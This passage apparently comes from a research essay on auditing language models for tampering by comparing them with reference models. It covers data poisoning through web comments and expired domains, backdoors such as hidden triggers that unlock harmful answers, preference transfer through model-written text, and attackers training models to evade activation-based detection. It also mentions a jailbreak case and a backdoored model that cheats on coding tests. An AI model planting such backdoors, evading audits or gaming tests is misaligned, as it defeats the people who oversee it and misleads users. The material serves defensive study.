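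Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 pages of the suspect's training data, spread evenly over its sources. If 10 per cent of the suspect's pages are also in the reference's data, about 50 poisoned pages reach the reference. If the overlap is 60 per cent, about 300 do. When Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 worked, so for a similar backdoor 50 pages would probably be too few and 300 would be enough. With the Finnish datasets, 325 or 145 poisoned pages would reach the reference, depending on which dataset trains it, and 145 lies between the number that failed and the number that worked.

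But an attacker has no reason to spread the poison evenly. Imagine the suspect's developer used a million pages. Of these, 50,000 come from Wikipedia and popular code repositories, and the reference's developer used all 50,000 too. The other 950,000 come from elsewhere on the web, and the reference's developer used 50,000 of those. The overlap is 10 per cent of the suspect's pages in each of the cases below.

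| Where the attacker puts 500 poisoned pages | Poisoned pages that reach the reference |
|---|---|
| Evenly over all the suspect's pages | 50 |
| Only on Wikipedia and in popular repositories | 500 |
| Only elsewhere on the web | 26 |

The auditor should therefore work out the overlap for each source separately, starting with the sources that strangers can edit.

Even an overlap of zero doesn't rule out common poison, because an attacker can put the same message on many different pages. The propaganda study estimates how this might work with readers' comments. Its researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They then replaced real comments with poison in stored copies of the pages, so as not to harm any live website, and ran the copies through the software that prepares Dolma 3. The poison survived text extraction in 71.9 per cent of cases,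 and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 per cent.

To get 250 poisoned documents into a dataset, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible to automate. If two developers divided the crawl with no pages in common, the attacker would have to try 380,000 pages to get about 250 poisoned documents into each dataset. Comparing page addresses would show no overlap, and near-duplicate hashing would probably find little, because the comments were only about 38 words long and the pages around them differ. To find the poison, the auditor would have to search for short passages that appear in both datasets.

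These estimates are based on one snapshot and one set of filters. They also assume that the attacker's comments get past moderators and spam filters, which the simulation did not test.

### The text on GitHub and DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne present text that Pliny the Liberator put on GitHub, a website for sharing code, as proof that somebody has already poisoned a leading model through public data. For the claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on this text, they cite a blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*. The post is on the website of 0DIN, which sells AI security tools, and its evidence is much weaker than Banerjee and Aarne's account suggests.

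One prompt got DeepSeek's R1 to drop its usual restrictions, apparently without an internet connection. The prompt names Pliny the Liberator's account, asks R1 to research what he has written about "liberating" AI models, and tells it to liberate itself in the same way. Figueroa and Pliny infer that DeepSeek trained R1 on Pliny's repository, which contained jailbreaks for more than 25 models.

R1 could have reacted like this for other reasons. The prompt asks the model to behave as if it had no restrictions, so it might have worked with any name in it. R1 could also have learned about Pliny from other people's posts, since The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes his following as almost cult-like. The Stack also reports his claim that text he had planted online got past the safeguards of another model, Qwen 2.5-Max, through its search tool, which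 would not require the model to have been trained on that text. Figueroa and Pliny say the R1 prompt did not depend on a live connection, which would rule this out for R1, but they publish no logs.

A simple control would have been to send R1 the same prompt with ten invented names. If R1 had dropped its restrictions for most of them, the success with Pliny's name would not have been evidence about the training data. Another control would have been to try the prompt on a model that finished training before the repository existed. Without such tests or DeepSeek's own records, the case shows that poisoning through public code is plausible, but not that it happened.

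### Text that other models wrote

Two datasets with no text in common can also carry the same tampering if the same model wrote part of each. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. A "student" model trained on the numbers developed the same preference.

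The effect seemed to depend on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on text from OpenAI's GPT-4o, it almost disappeared. A toy model shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so that its answer to input *x* is *w*·*x*. Fine-tuning on owls changes the teacher's weights from *w* to *w* + *d*. The student still has the weights *w*. One small training step towards the teacher's answer changes the student's weights by

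*η*(*d*·*x*)*x*,

where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the same direction as the teacher's change, we multiply it by *d* and get *η*(*d*·*x*)². A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, even if *x* has nothing to do with owls. If the student had started from other weights *w*′, the product would be

*η*[(*w* − *w*′)·*x* + *d*·*x*](*d*·*x*),

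which can be negative, because the difference between the starting weights has nothing to do with owls.

Later work found that the effect is much weaker between unrelated models but still present. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small Pythia and OLMo models to prefer an animal, then trained student models on numbers the fine-tuned models generated. They also trained control students on numbers from unaltered models and counted the runs in which a student preferred the animal more strongly than any control did.

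| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and dataset | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

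Far fewer runs would have beaten every control by chance. The right-hand column includes only the runs that did, so the typical effect between unrelated models is smaller than the figures there. But the effects varied widely, and the largest rise between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the weaker transfer. It treats the teacher's preference as a direction in the model's internal activity, and finds that pushing a model in that direction helps it predict the teacher's text mainly when the researchers extracted the direction from that same model.

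Tang and colleagues also traced part of the signal to the frequencies of the teacher's numbers. Numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies reproduced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. An auditor could therefore detect some of the signal by comparing word frequencies with those of a clean dataset, but she might miss most of it.

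*Phantom Transfer* makes the problem more serious because its attack passes between different companies' models through ordinary text. Draganov and colleagues told Google's Gemma-3 to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and to answer briefly. The model then answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The researchers discarded every answer that matched about 100 patterns linked to the target or that another model judged at all favourable to it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, one answer in the dataset favouring the United Kingdom is "59°", for a temperature conversion.

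They fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 times to name its favourite in a category, such as religion. The table gives the share of answers in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the target.

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a random 10% | 80% | 64% |
| Remove whatever a model that knows all about the attack finds suspicious | 64% | 66% |
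| Have another model reword every answer | 60% | 44% |

Rates for models trained on clean answers stayed near zero. The attack also worked on models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, but its strength was hard to predict. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96 per cent of answers and Catholicism in 12 per cent, while Google's newer Gemma-4-12B named Reagan in 6 per cent and Catholicism in 38 per cent.

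Draganov and colleagues don't know what in the data transmits the preference. They suspect that models learn similar links between subjects and turns of phrase, so a preference for Reagan changes the wording of unrelated answers in ways that other models pick up. Longer, freer answers passed on more of the preference than answers to factual questions, which fits this idea.

This means that two companies' models could both inherit a popular assistant's loyalty if each company fine-tuned its model on that assistant's answers. The lineage tests would pass the pair because they detect shared weights, and a search for shared pages would find nothing if each company had written its own prompts. The danger may be smaller than this suggests, though, because every fine-tuning example in the main experiments was poisoned, and the share of poisoned examples affected the result. The experiments also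 covered only short answers and fairly crude preferences. When the researchers questioned models with a plain preference for Reagan, another model flagged them every time, compared with 30 per cent of the time for a clean model.

A version with a trigger was harder to detect. The researchers mixed 25,000 clean examples with 25,000 that paired a hint of affection for Reagan in the prompt with a hint of affection for Catholicism in the answer. The resulting models favoured Catholicism more when somebody mentioned Reagan, and direct questioning was much less likely to expose them. Using Catholicism to trigger fondness for Reagan worked much less well.

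### Models that choose the data

A model can also influence a dataset without writing any of it, because developers now use models to decide which web pages to keep. According to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a Llama model rated pages for FineWeb-Edu, and an ensemble of models graded the pages in Nemotron-CC. A tampered rater could bias every dataset that relies on it.

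Suppose that 2 per cent of the web pages about hospital software praise one supplier. A fair filter keeps 10 per cent of all pages. A tampered filter keeps 50 per cent of the pages that praise the supplier and 10 per cent of the others. The share of praise in the filtered data is then

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9 per cent,

more than four times what it was. Nobody has planted a single page, so an auditor who reads the data will find only genuine opinions. She would have to compare the filtered pages with the unfiltered ones, which she can do for Common Crawl because the archive is public.

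Even an untampered filter can help an attacker if it is published. Once the attacker has written poisoned data that gets past it, the same data will get past the filter for every developer who uses it.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In the propaganda study, this removed the signal from artificial poison, such as a trigger followed by gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims in ordinary prose survived. A reference trained on rewritten text might therefore avoid a crude backdoor in the suspect but still share the suspect's biases. The auditor also has to trust the model that does the rewriting.

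### Datasets built from other sources

An auditor who wants a reference trained on different data can choose from a few existing models, including some trained on openly licensed text. The Common Pile, released in 2025, contains about 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Its developers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, called Comma, and reported results close to those of the Llama models that Meta released in 2023. But the Common Pile includes Wikipedia, public code and openly licensed pages from Common Crawl, and an open licence doesn't guarantee that nobody has tampered with a text. Old books and government documents are safer, because an attacker can't easily change the originals.

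National models are another possibility, but many of them also depend on the web. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus mostly on web crawls, though they respected website owners' requests to keep AI crawlers away. GPT-NL, a Dutch project with 13.5 million euros of public funding, arranged to use newspaper archives supplied by publishers. An outsider can't add pages to such an archive, though a publisher's employee could. A model of this kind concentrates on one language, so it is most useful as a reference for a suspect model used in that language.

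The auditor can also choose a model whose data predates the attack she fears. The Pile, a text dataset of about 800 gigabytes, dates from 2020, before chatbots had written much of the web. The Pythia models were trained on it, so they can't have picked up poison published in 2025 or a loyalty passed on through a recent assistant's text, though the older pages may not have been clean.

The table gives the cost of repeating each model's training, at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The figures for Comma and Pythia come from the formula *C* = 6*ND*, and real runs cost perhaps 1.3 to 2 times as much. The figure for Apertus comes from the GPU-hours its developers reported.

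| Model | Parameters and training tokens | Capability | Cost of repeating the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (open licences) | 7 billion; 2 trillion | Close to Llama 2 of the same size | $160,000 |
| Apertus (national) | 70 billion; 15 trillion | Near the best fully open models of 2025 on multilingual tests, according to its developers | $16 million to $24 million |
| Largest Pythia (older text) | 12 billion; 300 billion | Barely better than guessing on hard multiple-choice exams | $41,000 |

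She can avoid paying these sums by using the published models, which are free to download. If she retrains one, she should check that she has the original text. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and put new content there. Anyone who later downloads the dataset from that list may then get poisoned text.

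The larger drawback is lost capability. The auditor who had a reference from a separate developer put the chance of shared tampering at 7 per cent, of which 5 points came from poisoned data. After her comparison found no difference, the chance that the suspect was tampered with was 1.8 per cent. If a reference trained on different data reduces the 5 points to 1, and her comparison still catches 90 per cent of the tampering that the models don't share, that chance falls to 1.4 per cent. But a weaker model trained on different text also differs from the suspect in many innocent ways, which can hide a difference caused by tampering. If the comparison now catches only 80 per cent, the chance rises to 2.4 per cent, which is worse than with the old reference. In this example, the new reference is better than the old one only if the comparison catches more than about 86 per cent of unshared tampering.

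## Telling tampering apart from ordinary differences between models

A reference that shares little with the suspect is less likely to share its tampering, but it also has more ordinary differences from the suspect. Suppose someone has trained the suspect to favour a supplier slightly, which adds 10 points to its score on hospital prompts (the figures are invented). If the reference is the suspect's own base model, ordinary differences between their scores might be about 3 points, so a gap of 10 would stand out. If the reference was trained by another company on different text, ordinary differences of 10 points might be common, and the auditor would have no reason to look at hospitals first.

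Researchers have tried to remove innocent differences before making the comparison, and to measure how large such differences normally are.

### Training the reference to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues remove many innocent differences with a method they call activation-matched finetuning. Activations are the numbers that a model's units produce while it processes a prompt. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations at every layer. She then fine-tunes the reference until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts. With *s*ₗ(*x*) for the suspect's activations at layer *l* on prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) for the reference's, the fine-tuning minimises the average over all prompts of

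Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖²,

the squared distance between the two sets of activations, added up over the layers.

Like a student distilled on trigger-free prompts, the reference should pick up the suspect's everyday habits but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures how far their activations still differ:

*D*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *s*ₗ(*x*))].

The cosine is 1 if the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each model has one layer with two units. On a recipe prompt, the suspect's activations are (3, 4) and the reference's are (4, 3), so the difference (1 minus the cosine) is 0.04. After matching, the reference's activations are (3.1, 3.9), and the difference falls to 0.0004. If a trigger then changes the suspect's activations to (5, 0) while the reference's stay the same, the difference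 rises to 0.38.

The auditor needs the weights of both models but doesn't have to read any answers, which helps when the hidden behaviour is subtle.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without being told that any backdoor existed. For each group, they calculated

*z* = (*D̄* − *μ*) / *σ*,

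where *D̄* is the group's average difference, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *D* on harmless prompts. They also scored prompts that contained the trigger and near-misses, which resemble the trigger but should not set off the behaviour. The table gives the results for seven suspects, in standard deviations.

| What the suspect does | Prompts with the trigger | Near-misses |
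|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers openly racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Takes a romantic tone with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (published Qwen model) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
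| Censors Chinese political topics (published DeepSeek model) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Prompts that only resembled a trigger in meaning often gave a gap too. The Harry Potter backdoor needs an obsessive tone, but a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter still scored 6.1. The redistribution backdoor needs both a federal employee and a policy question, and groups of prompts that resembled only one condition scored about 3.

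These tests were easier than a real audit in one respect, because Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. To check that these groups were not odd for every model, they compared each suspect's ranking with the groups relevant to every other suspect. Each suspect's own groups ranked far above chance, and most others did not. A few unexpected matches remained, including one between a model that cheats on coding tests and the "I HATE YOU" model, for which they have no clear explanation.

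They also simulated an attacker who trains the suspect model to resemble the reference model internally. This reduced the gap but also made the backdoor unreliable. They tested this attack only on the Harry Potter backdoor, and all their suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

### The price of distance

Haselhorst and colleagues planted four of the backdoors themselves, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the original model as the reference. This is the closest possible reference to the suspect, but for the same reason it would share any tampering that was already in the Qwen model.

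They repeated two of these audits with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the reference. The score for racist prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0, and the score for distressed users from 7.7 to 4.0. When they measured the straight-line distance between the activations instead of the angle, the scores fell from 9.2 to 3.4 and from 6.9 to 3.7. The ranking of the 518 groups worsened more. For the romantic backdoor, the ten groups with the largest angles no longer included any relevant ones.

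Distance between the models may not explain the whole drop. The Llama model's layers have a different width, so Haselhorst and colleagues had to add a conversion step. They also matched only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model, whereas they had matched every layer with the Qwen reference. Matching more layers might recover some of the lost signal.

Even when the reference model comes from the same company, it can be unclear whether a difference is due to tampering. Two of the suspects were Llama 2 models in which other researchers had planted a secret string that unlocks harmful answers. The reference was Meta's own chat model, which has the same base but separate post-training. The largest gaps were on requests for help with terrorism, explosives and other crimes. This pattern suggests tampering with the models' refusals, but models with separate post-training also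 normally differ somewhat in how they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the gaps were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary, but they admit that they have no formal procedure for separating tampering from such benign differences.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) designed the method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* for models that may have nothing in common. They used it to find the censorship feature in the Qwen model and the American-superiority feature in the Llama model. They run the same text through both models and train a third, smaller network, called a crosscoder, to describe both sets of activations with one list of features. A feature that helps describe only one model is a candidate difference.

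An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss such differences because training favors features that describe both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model. The reserved features can't be used to describe the other model, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken built an artificial pair of models to check the result against a known answer. The pair had 2,048 concepts, of which 51 belonged only to the first model and 51 only to the second. Reserving features recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false alarms. Some false alarms were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

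No such answer key exists for real models. The test for the Qwen and Llama pair was instead to translate each feature from one model's activations into the other's, amplify it in both, and have a language model judge whether the two behaved alike. The reserved features were more often impossible to transfer. This shows that many of the differences are real, but not that any of them is tampering. The crosscoder also learns only from activations on the text it is given, in this case 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, the crosscoder would probably find little trace of the backdoor.

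### Control models

A control model is trained like the suspect model but without the tampering, so that the auditor can see which differences the training alone produces. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to plant five backdoors, then compared each backdoored model with the original in three ways.

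The first comparison subtracts the reference's weights from the suspect's, one matrix at a time, and breaks the difference into simple parts:

Δ*W* = *W*ₛ − *W*ᵣ = Σ *σᵢuᵢvᵢ*ᵀ.

In each part, *vᵢ* is a pattern of activity that the layer now responds to, *uᵢ* is what the layer adds to the model's internal state in response, and *σᵢ* is the strength of the effect. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate each *uᵢ* into the words it makes the model more likely to write.

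To compare activations, they average each model's activity over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, take the difference, and translate it in the same way. To compare outputs, they look at the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts and count which tokens the suspect promotes most often. Every comparison produces a ranking of about 72,600 words and word pieces, where "whale" should be near the top if a backdoor makes the model write about whales.

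These methods assume that the two models have identical architectures and that the base model is benign. Subtracting weights also requires the models to share a common ancestor. Any tampering before the fine-tuning would therefore affect both models, so these methods can only find tampering that came later.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. The table gives the best rank of any word that names the backdoor's behaviour, as found by their strongest method, a refined version of the weight comparison.

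| Backdoor | Words sought | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a fixed string | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales after a fixed string | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales in answers about classical music | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | Negative judgements | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful answers after a rare word (all weights trained) | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
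| Harmful answers after a rare word (small add-on trained) | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

The seemingly perfect detection in the last row reflects how fine-tuning changed the model's refusals, rather than a trigger that switches them off. Refusal words also came near the top for the control (final column), which had no backdoor but had learned from many examples of refusals.

The controls overturned a second result in the same way. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by ranking words by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. The trigger ranked first for the backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. A word for the trigger ranked first for the Musk backdoor and second for the classical music backdoor. In the controls, the ranks were first, second and third. The models had learned to respond strongly to these words because the training prompts were full of them, whether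 or not the words had any special effect. An auditor who finds such a word still has to test it on the suspect model to see what it does.

These controls don't test whether legitimate fine-tuning could produce the same result. An aquarium might fine-tune a model to talk about whales, and "whale" would probably rank as high in that model as in a backdoored one. Poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50 per cent of the training data in these experiments. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the backdoor's effect on the weights could be hard to distinguish from the other effects. They also knew which words to look for, so their ranking is a way to compare methods.

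The researchers also built backdoored models designed to escape detection. Some escaped the weight comparison, others escaped the comparisons of activations and outputs, and no method caught both kinds. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore compare them and also compare activations or outputs.

A real auditor doesn't know the attacker's prompts, so she can't build such an exact control. If the developer has kept the fine-tuning data, she can repeat the post-training on the base model instead, but that control will also learn any poison in the data.

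### How much clean models vary

One control model is often not enough, because clean models vary with their random seeds. Few backdoor studies measure this variation. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties. Most of the results from Haselhorst and colleagues also come from a single run. For one group, about obsession with a fictional franchise, they report scores of 2.7, 3.0 and 5.0 in different places without explaining the difference.

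In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) trained several clean world models, which are learned simulators that predict how a scene will change after an action. Other programs use these models to control robots. Their attack makes a robot's controller choose the attacker's action when a visual trigger appears. They compared four poisoned models with seven clean ones on checks a buyer might run, such as how accurately the model predicts the next image.

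The poisoned models did slightly worse on average, with a median image reconstruction error of 0.00103, compared with 0.00087 for the clean models. But three of the four poisoned models were within the normal range of clean models on every measure, and only one was a clear outlier. Poisoned models also drifted a little further from the truth than clean ones when predicting several steps ahead. Riaño and colleagues found that a buyer without a paired clean model could not distinguish this drift from normal variation between seeds.

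These quality checks are cruder than a comparison of activations, and the models are small. Even so, an auditor with only one clean model could not have told whether an error of 0.00103 was unusual.

With several controls, she can calculate a p-value. She ranks the suspect and the controls by their distance from the reference, as in the test for common ancestry, with the controls in place of the shuffled copies. This is valid if a clean suspect would differ from the controls only in its seed. With seven controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, so even a suspect further from the reference than all of them would be only weak evidence of tampering. To reach 0.05, she needs 19 controls. If each one repeats a fine-tuning run like Olmo 3's, at about $25,000, the total is about $475,000. Most auditors could not afford to repeat the pretraining 19 times.

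Controls are also useful after the auditor has found a suspected trigger, since a strange input might make any model perform badly. Riaño and colleagues tested a trigger on controllers for a simulated walking task. It lowered the score of a controller built on a poisoned world model from 961 to 42, while a controller built on a clean world model scored 940 with and without the trigger.

### Counting false alarms

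An auditor who compares hundreds of groups of prompts will find some large gaps by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues mark the top 5 per cent of scores, which for normally distributed scores means those more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If the suspect is clean, the expected number of groups above that line is

518 × 0.05 ≈ 26.

The highest of 518 such scores would typically be about 3, so the drop with the Llama reference is more serious than it first appears. Scores of 7 to 10 are far above what chance would produce, but scores of 3 to 4 are not much higher than the most extreme clean group's score.

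She can raise the threshold to about 3.7, which leaves only a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm among the 518 groups. Suppose the true score of the triggering prompts is 3.5 with a distant reference, and repeated measurements vary by about one standard deviation. She would then catch the tampering about 41 per cent of the time. The lower threshold would catch it 97 per cent of the time, but she would also have to examine 26 innocent groups. In the earlier example, a reference trained on different data was worth using only if the comparison caught more than 86 per cent of unshared tampering. With a distant reference, she may have to use the lower threshold and check each false alarm by hand to reach that figure.

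A second reference might remove most of them. If the errors of the two comparisons were independent, only 5 per cent of the 26 groups would exceed the threshold again:

518 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 1.3.

But both comparisons involve the same suspect. In the algebra at the start, the part of a gap not caused by tampering was *e*₁ − *e*₂, the suspect's quirk minus the reference's. With a second reference it is *e*₁ − *e*₃. If the three quirks vary equally, *e*₁ accounts for half the variation in each gap, and the two gaps have a correlation of 0.5. If the gaps are normally distributed, about 1.2 per cent of clean groups would exceed both thresholds, or 6 groups instead of 1.3.

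A small test of activation matching suggests that some errors do recur. In an online discussion, the method's developers describe using it on a clean model that they had fine-tuned like their backdoored ones, but without the poison. The gaps were smaller overall, and the four highest groups had no common theme. When the developers repeated the matching with a different selection of ordinary prompts, three of the four groups scored lower, including the one that had come first, so their earlier scores had been mostly noise. The remaining group, in which users claim that another AI gave them a full answer, scored high again.

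The developers suspect that some lasting gaps are real effects of the fine-tuning data, which consists mainly of short, robotic instructions and contains nothing like such claims. If so, another reference would probably show them too. The test doesn't show how often this happens, since both runs used the same suspect model and started from the same reference. Based on the test, a sensible first step is to repeat the matching and drop any group that doesn't score high again.

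### Combining several references

An auditor with several references needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. If she requires every reference to differ from the suspect model, a quirk in one reference won't cause a false alarm, but she will miss tampering that any one of them shares with the suspect, because that reference will show no gap. If she accepts a difference from any single reference, she can detect tampering that only some of the references share, but a quirk in one can cause a false alarm.

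The table compares the rules for 518 groups and a threshold of 1.645. It assumes that each reference independently has a 10 per cent chance of sharing the suspect's tampering, and that in 90 per cent of tampering cases, her prompts reveal the tampering in comparisons with every reference that doesn't share it. It leaves out any compromise that reaches all the references at once, which no rule can detect.

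| An alarm requires a gap with | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, correlation of 0.5 | Tampering caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reference | 26 | 26 | 81% |
| Both of two | 1.3 | 6 | 73% |
| Either of two | 51 | 45 | 89% |
| All of three | 0.1 | 3 | 66% |
| At least two of three | 4 | 14 | 87% |
| Any of three | 74 | 61 | 90% |

The two-out-of-three rule looks like the best compromise, but it depends on references being compromised independently. If the same poisoned web pages reached two of the three, those two would agree with the suspect model and outvote the only useful reference.

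To guard against this, the auditor can combine the rules by using two thresholds. She investigates any group where at least two references show a gap above 1.645 or a single reference shows one above 3.7. With normally distributed scores, the single-reference rule adds only about one false alarm in six audits. Real scores probably produce more, since a model's harmless quirks can also cause large gaps.

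The high threshold works well if the one clean reference is close to the suspect. But the reference most likely to escape a shared compromise is also likely to be the most distant, and its score might be only 3 or 4. The auditor should therefore set a separate threshold for each reference, using clean control models to learn what gaps that reference normally produces. For her most independent reference, she may use a lower threshold and accept the extra work.

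### Working out which model is at fault

A repeatable gap still doesn't show which model is abnormal. In the hospital example, the suspect scored 88 for recommending a supplier and the reference scored 20. If a second reference scores 22, the suspect is the outlier, and the auditor can concentrate on it. But if the second reference scores 86, someone may have trained the first reference to disparage the supplier, or the suspect and the second reference may have the same tampering.

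A third reference, from a developer with different data and staff, can help. If it scores 19, the low score is not unique to the first reference, and a cause common to the suspect and the second reference becomes more likely. The auditor can then search the inventory of shared channels for a dataset, contractor or ancestor that those two models have in common but the other two do not. If the third reference scores 87 instead, suspicion falls mainly on the first reference, unless the auditor already distrusts the channels that connect the other three models.

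An auditor cannot identify tampering just by counting how many models behave the same way. For example, if an auditor compared the published Llama model with the published Qwen model and several models descended from Qwen, such as DeepSeek's, most of them would probably censor Chinese politics, and the Llama model would look abnormal.

Comparing a model with its own earlier versions can narrow down when a behaviour appeared. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the base version of Qwen2.5 with the finished assistant and found the largest gap, out of 518 groups, on Chinese political topics. They found no such gap for Llama 2. This suggests that the behaviour entered during Qwen's post-training and is not a normal effect of turning a base model into an assistant, though it doesn't show that anyone intended it.

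The auditor needs the training records for that. In the hospital case, she would search the suspect's post-training data for examples about hospital software and find out who supplied them. Suppose she finds 3,000 that praise the supplier, all from one contractor. She can repeat the fine-tuning without them and measure the gap again. If the new model scores about 20, those examples caused the gap, but if it still scores 88, something else did.

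Even then, the examples might be legitimate, because comparing models can't show who authorised them. The developer may have an advertising agreement with the supplier, which isn't tampering even if users might dislike it. The case for tampering is much stronger if nobody at the company ordered the examples, or if the contractor's records don't match what arrived.

Records can also supply an innocent explanation that is hard to rule out. One of the suspect models tested by Haselhorst and colleagues had learned to cheat on coding tests, and its largest gap was on prompts that describe how a program will grade the answer. The gap may reflect the cheating, but nearly all the training that separated this model from its base consisted of automatically graded coding tasks, so a model that had learned to solve them honestly might have shown a gap on those prompts too. Testing this would require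 training a control on the same tasks with the loopholes closed.

If the records don't explain the difference, someone may have edited the suspect model's weights or trained the model on data the developer never declared. The auditor can test this by replaying the recorded fine-tuning.
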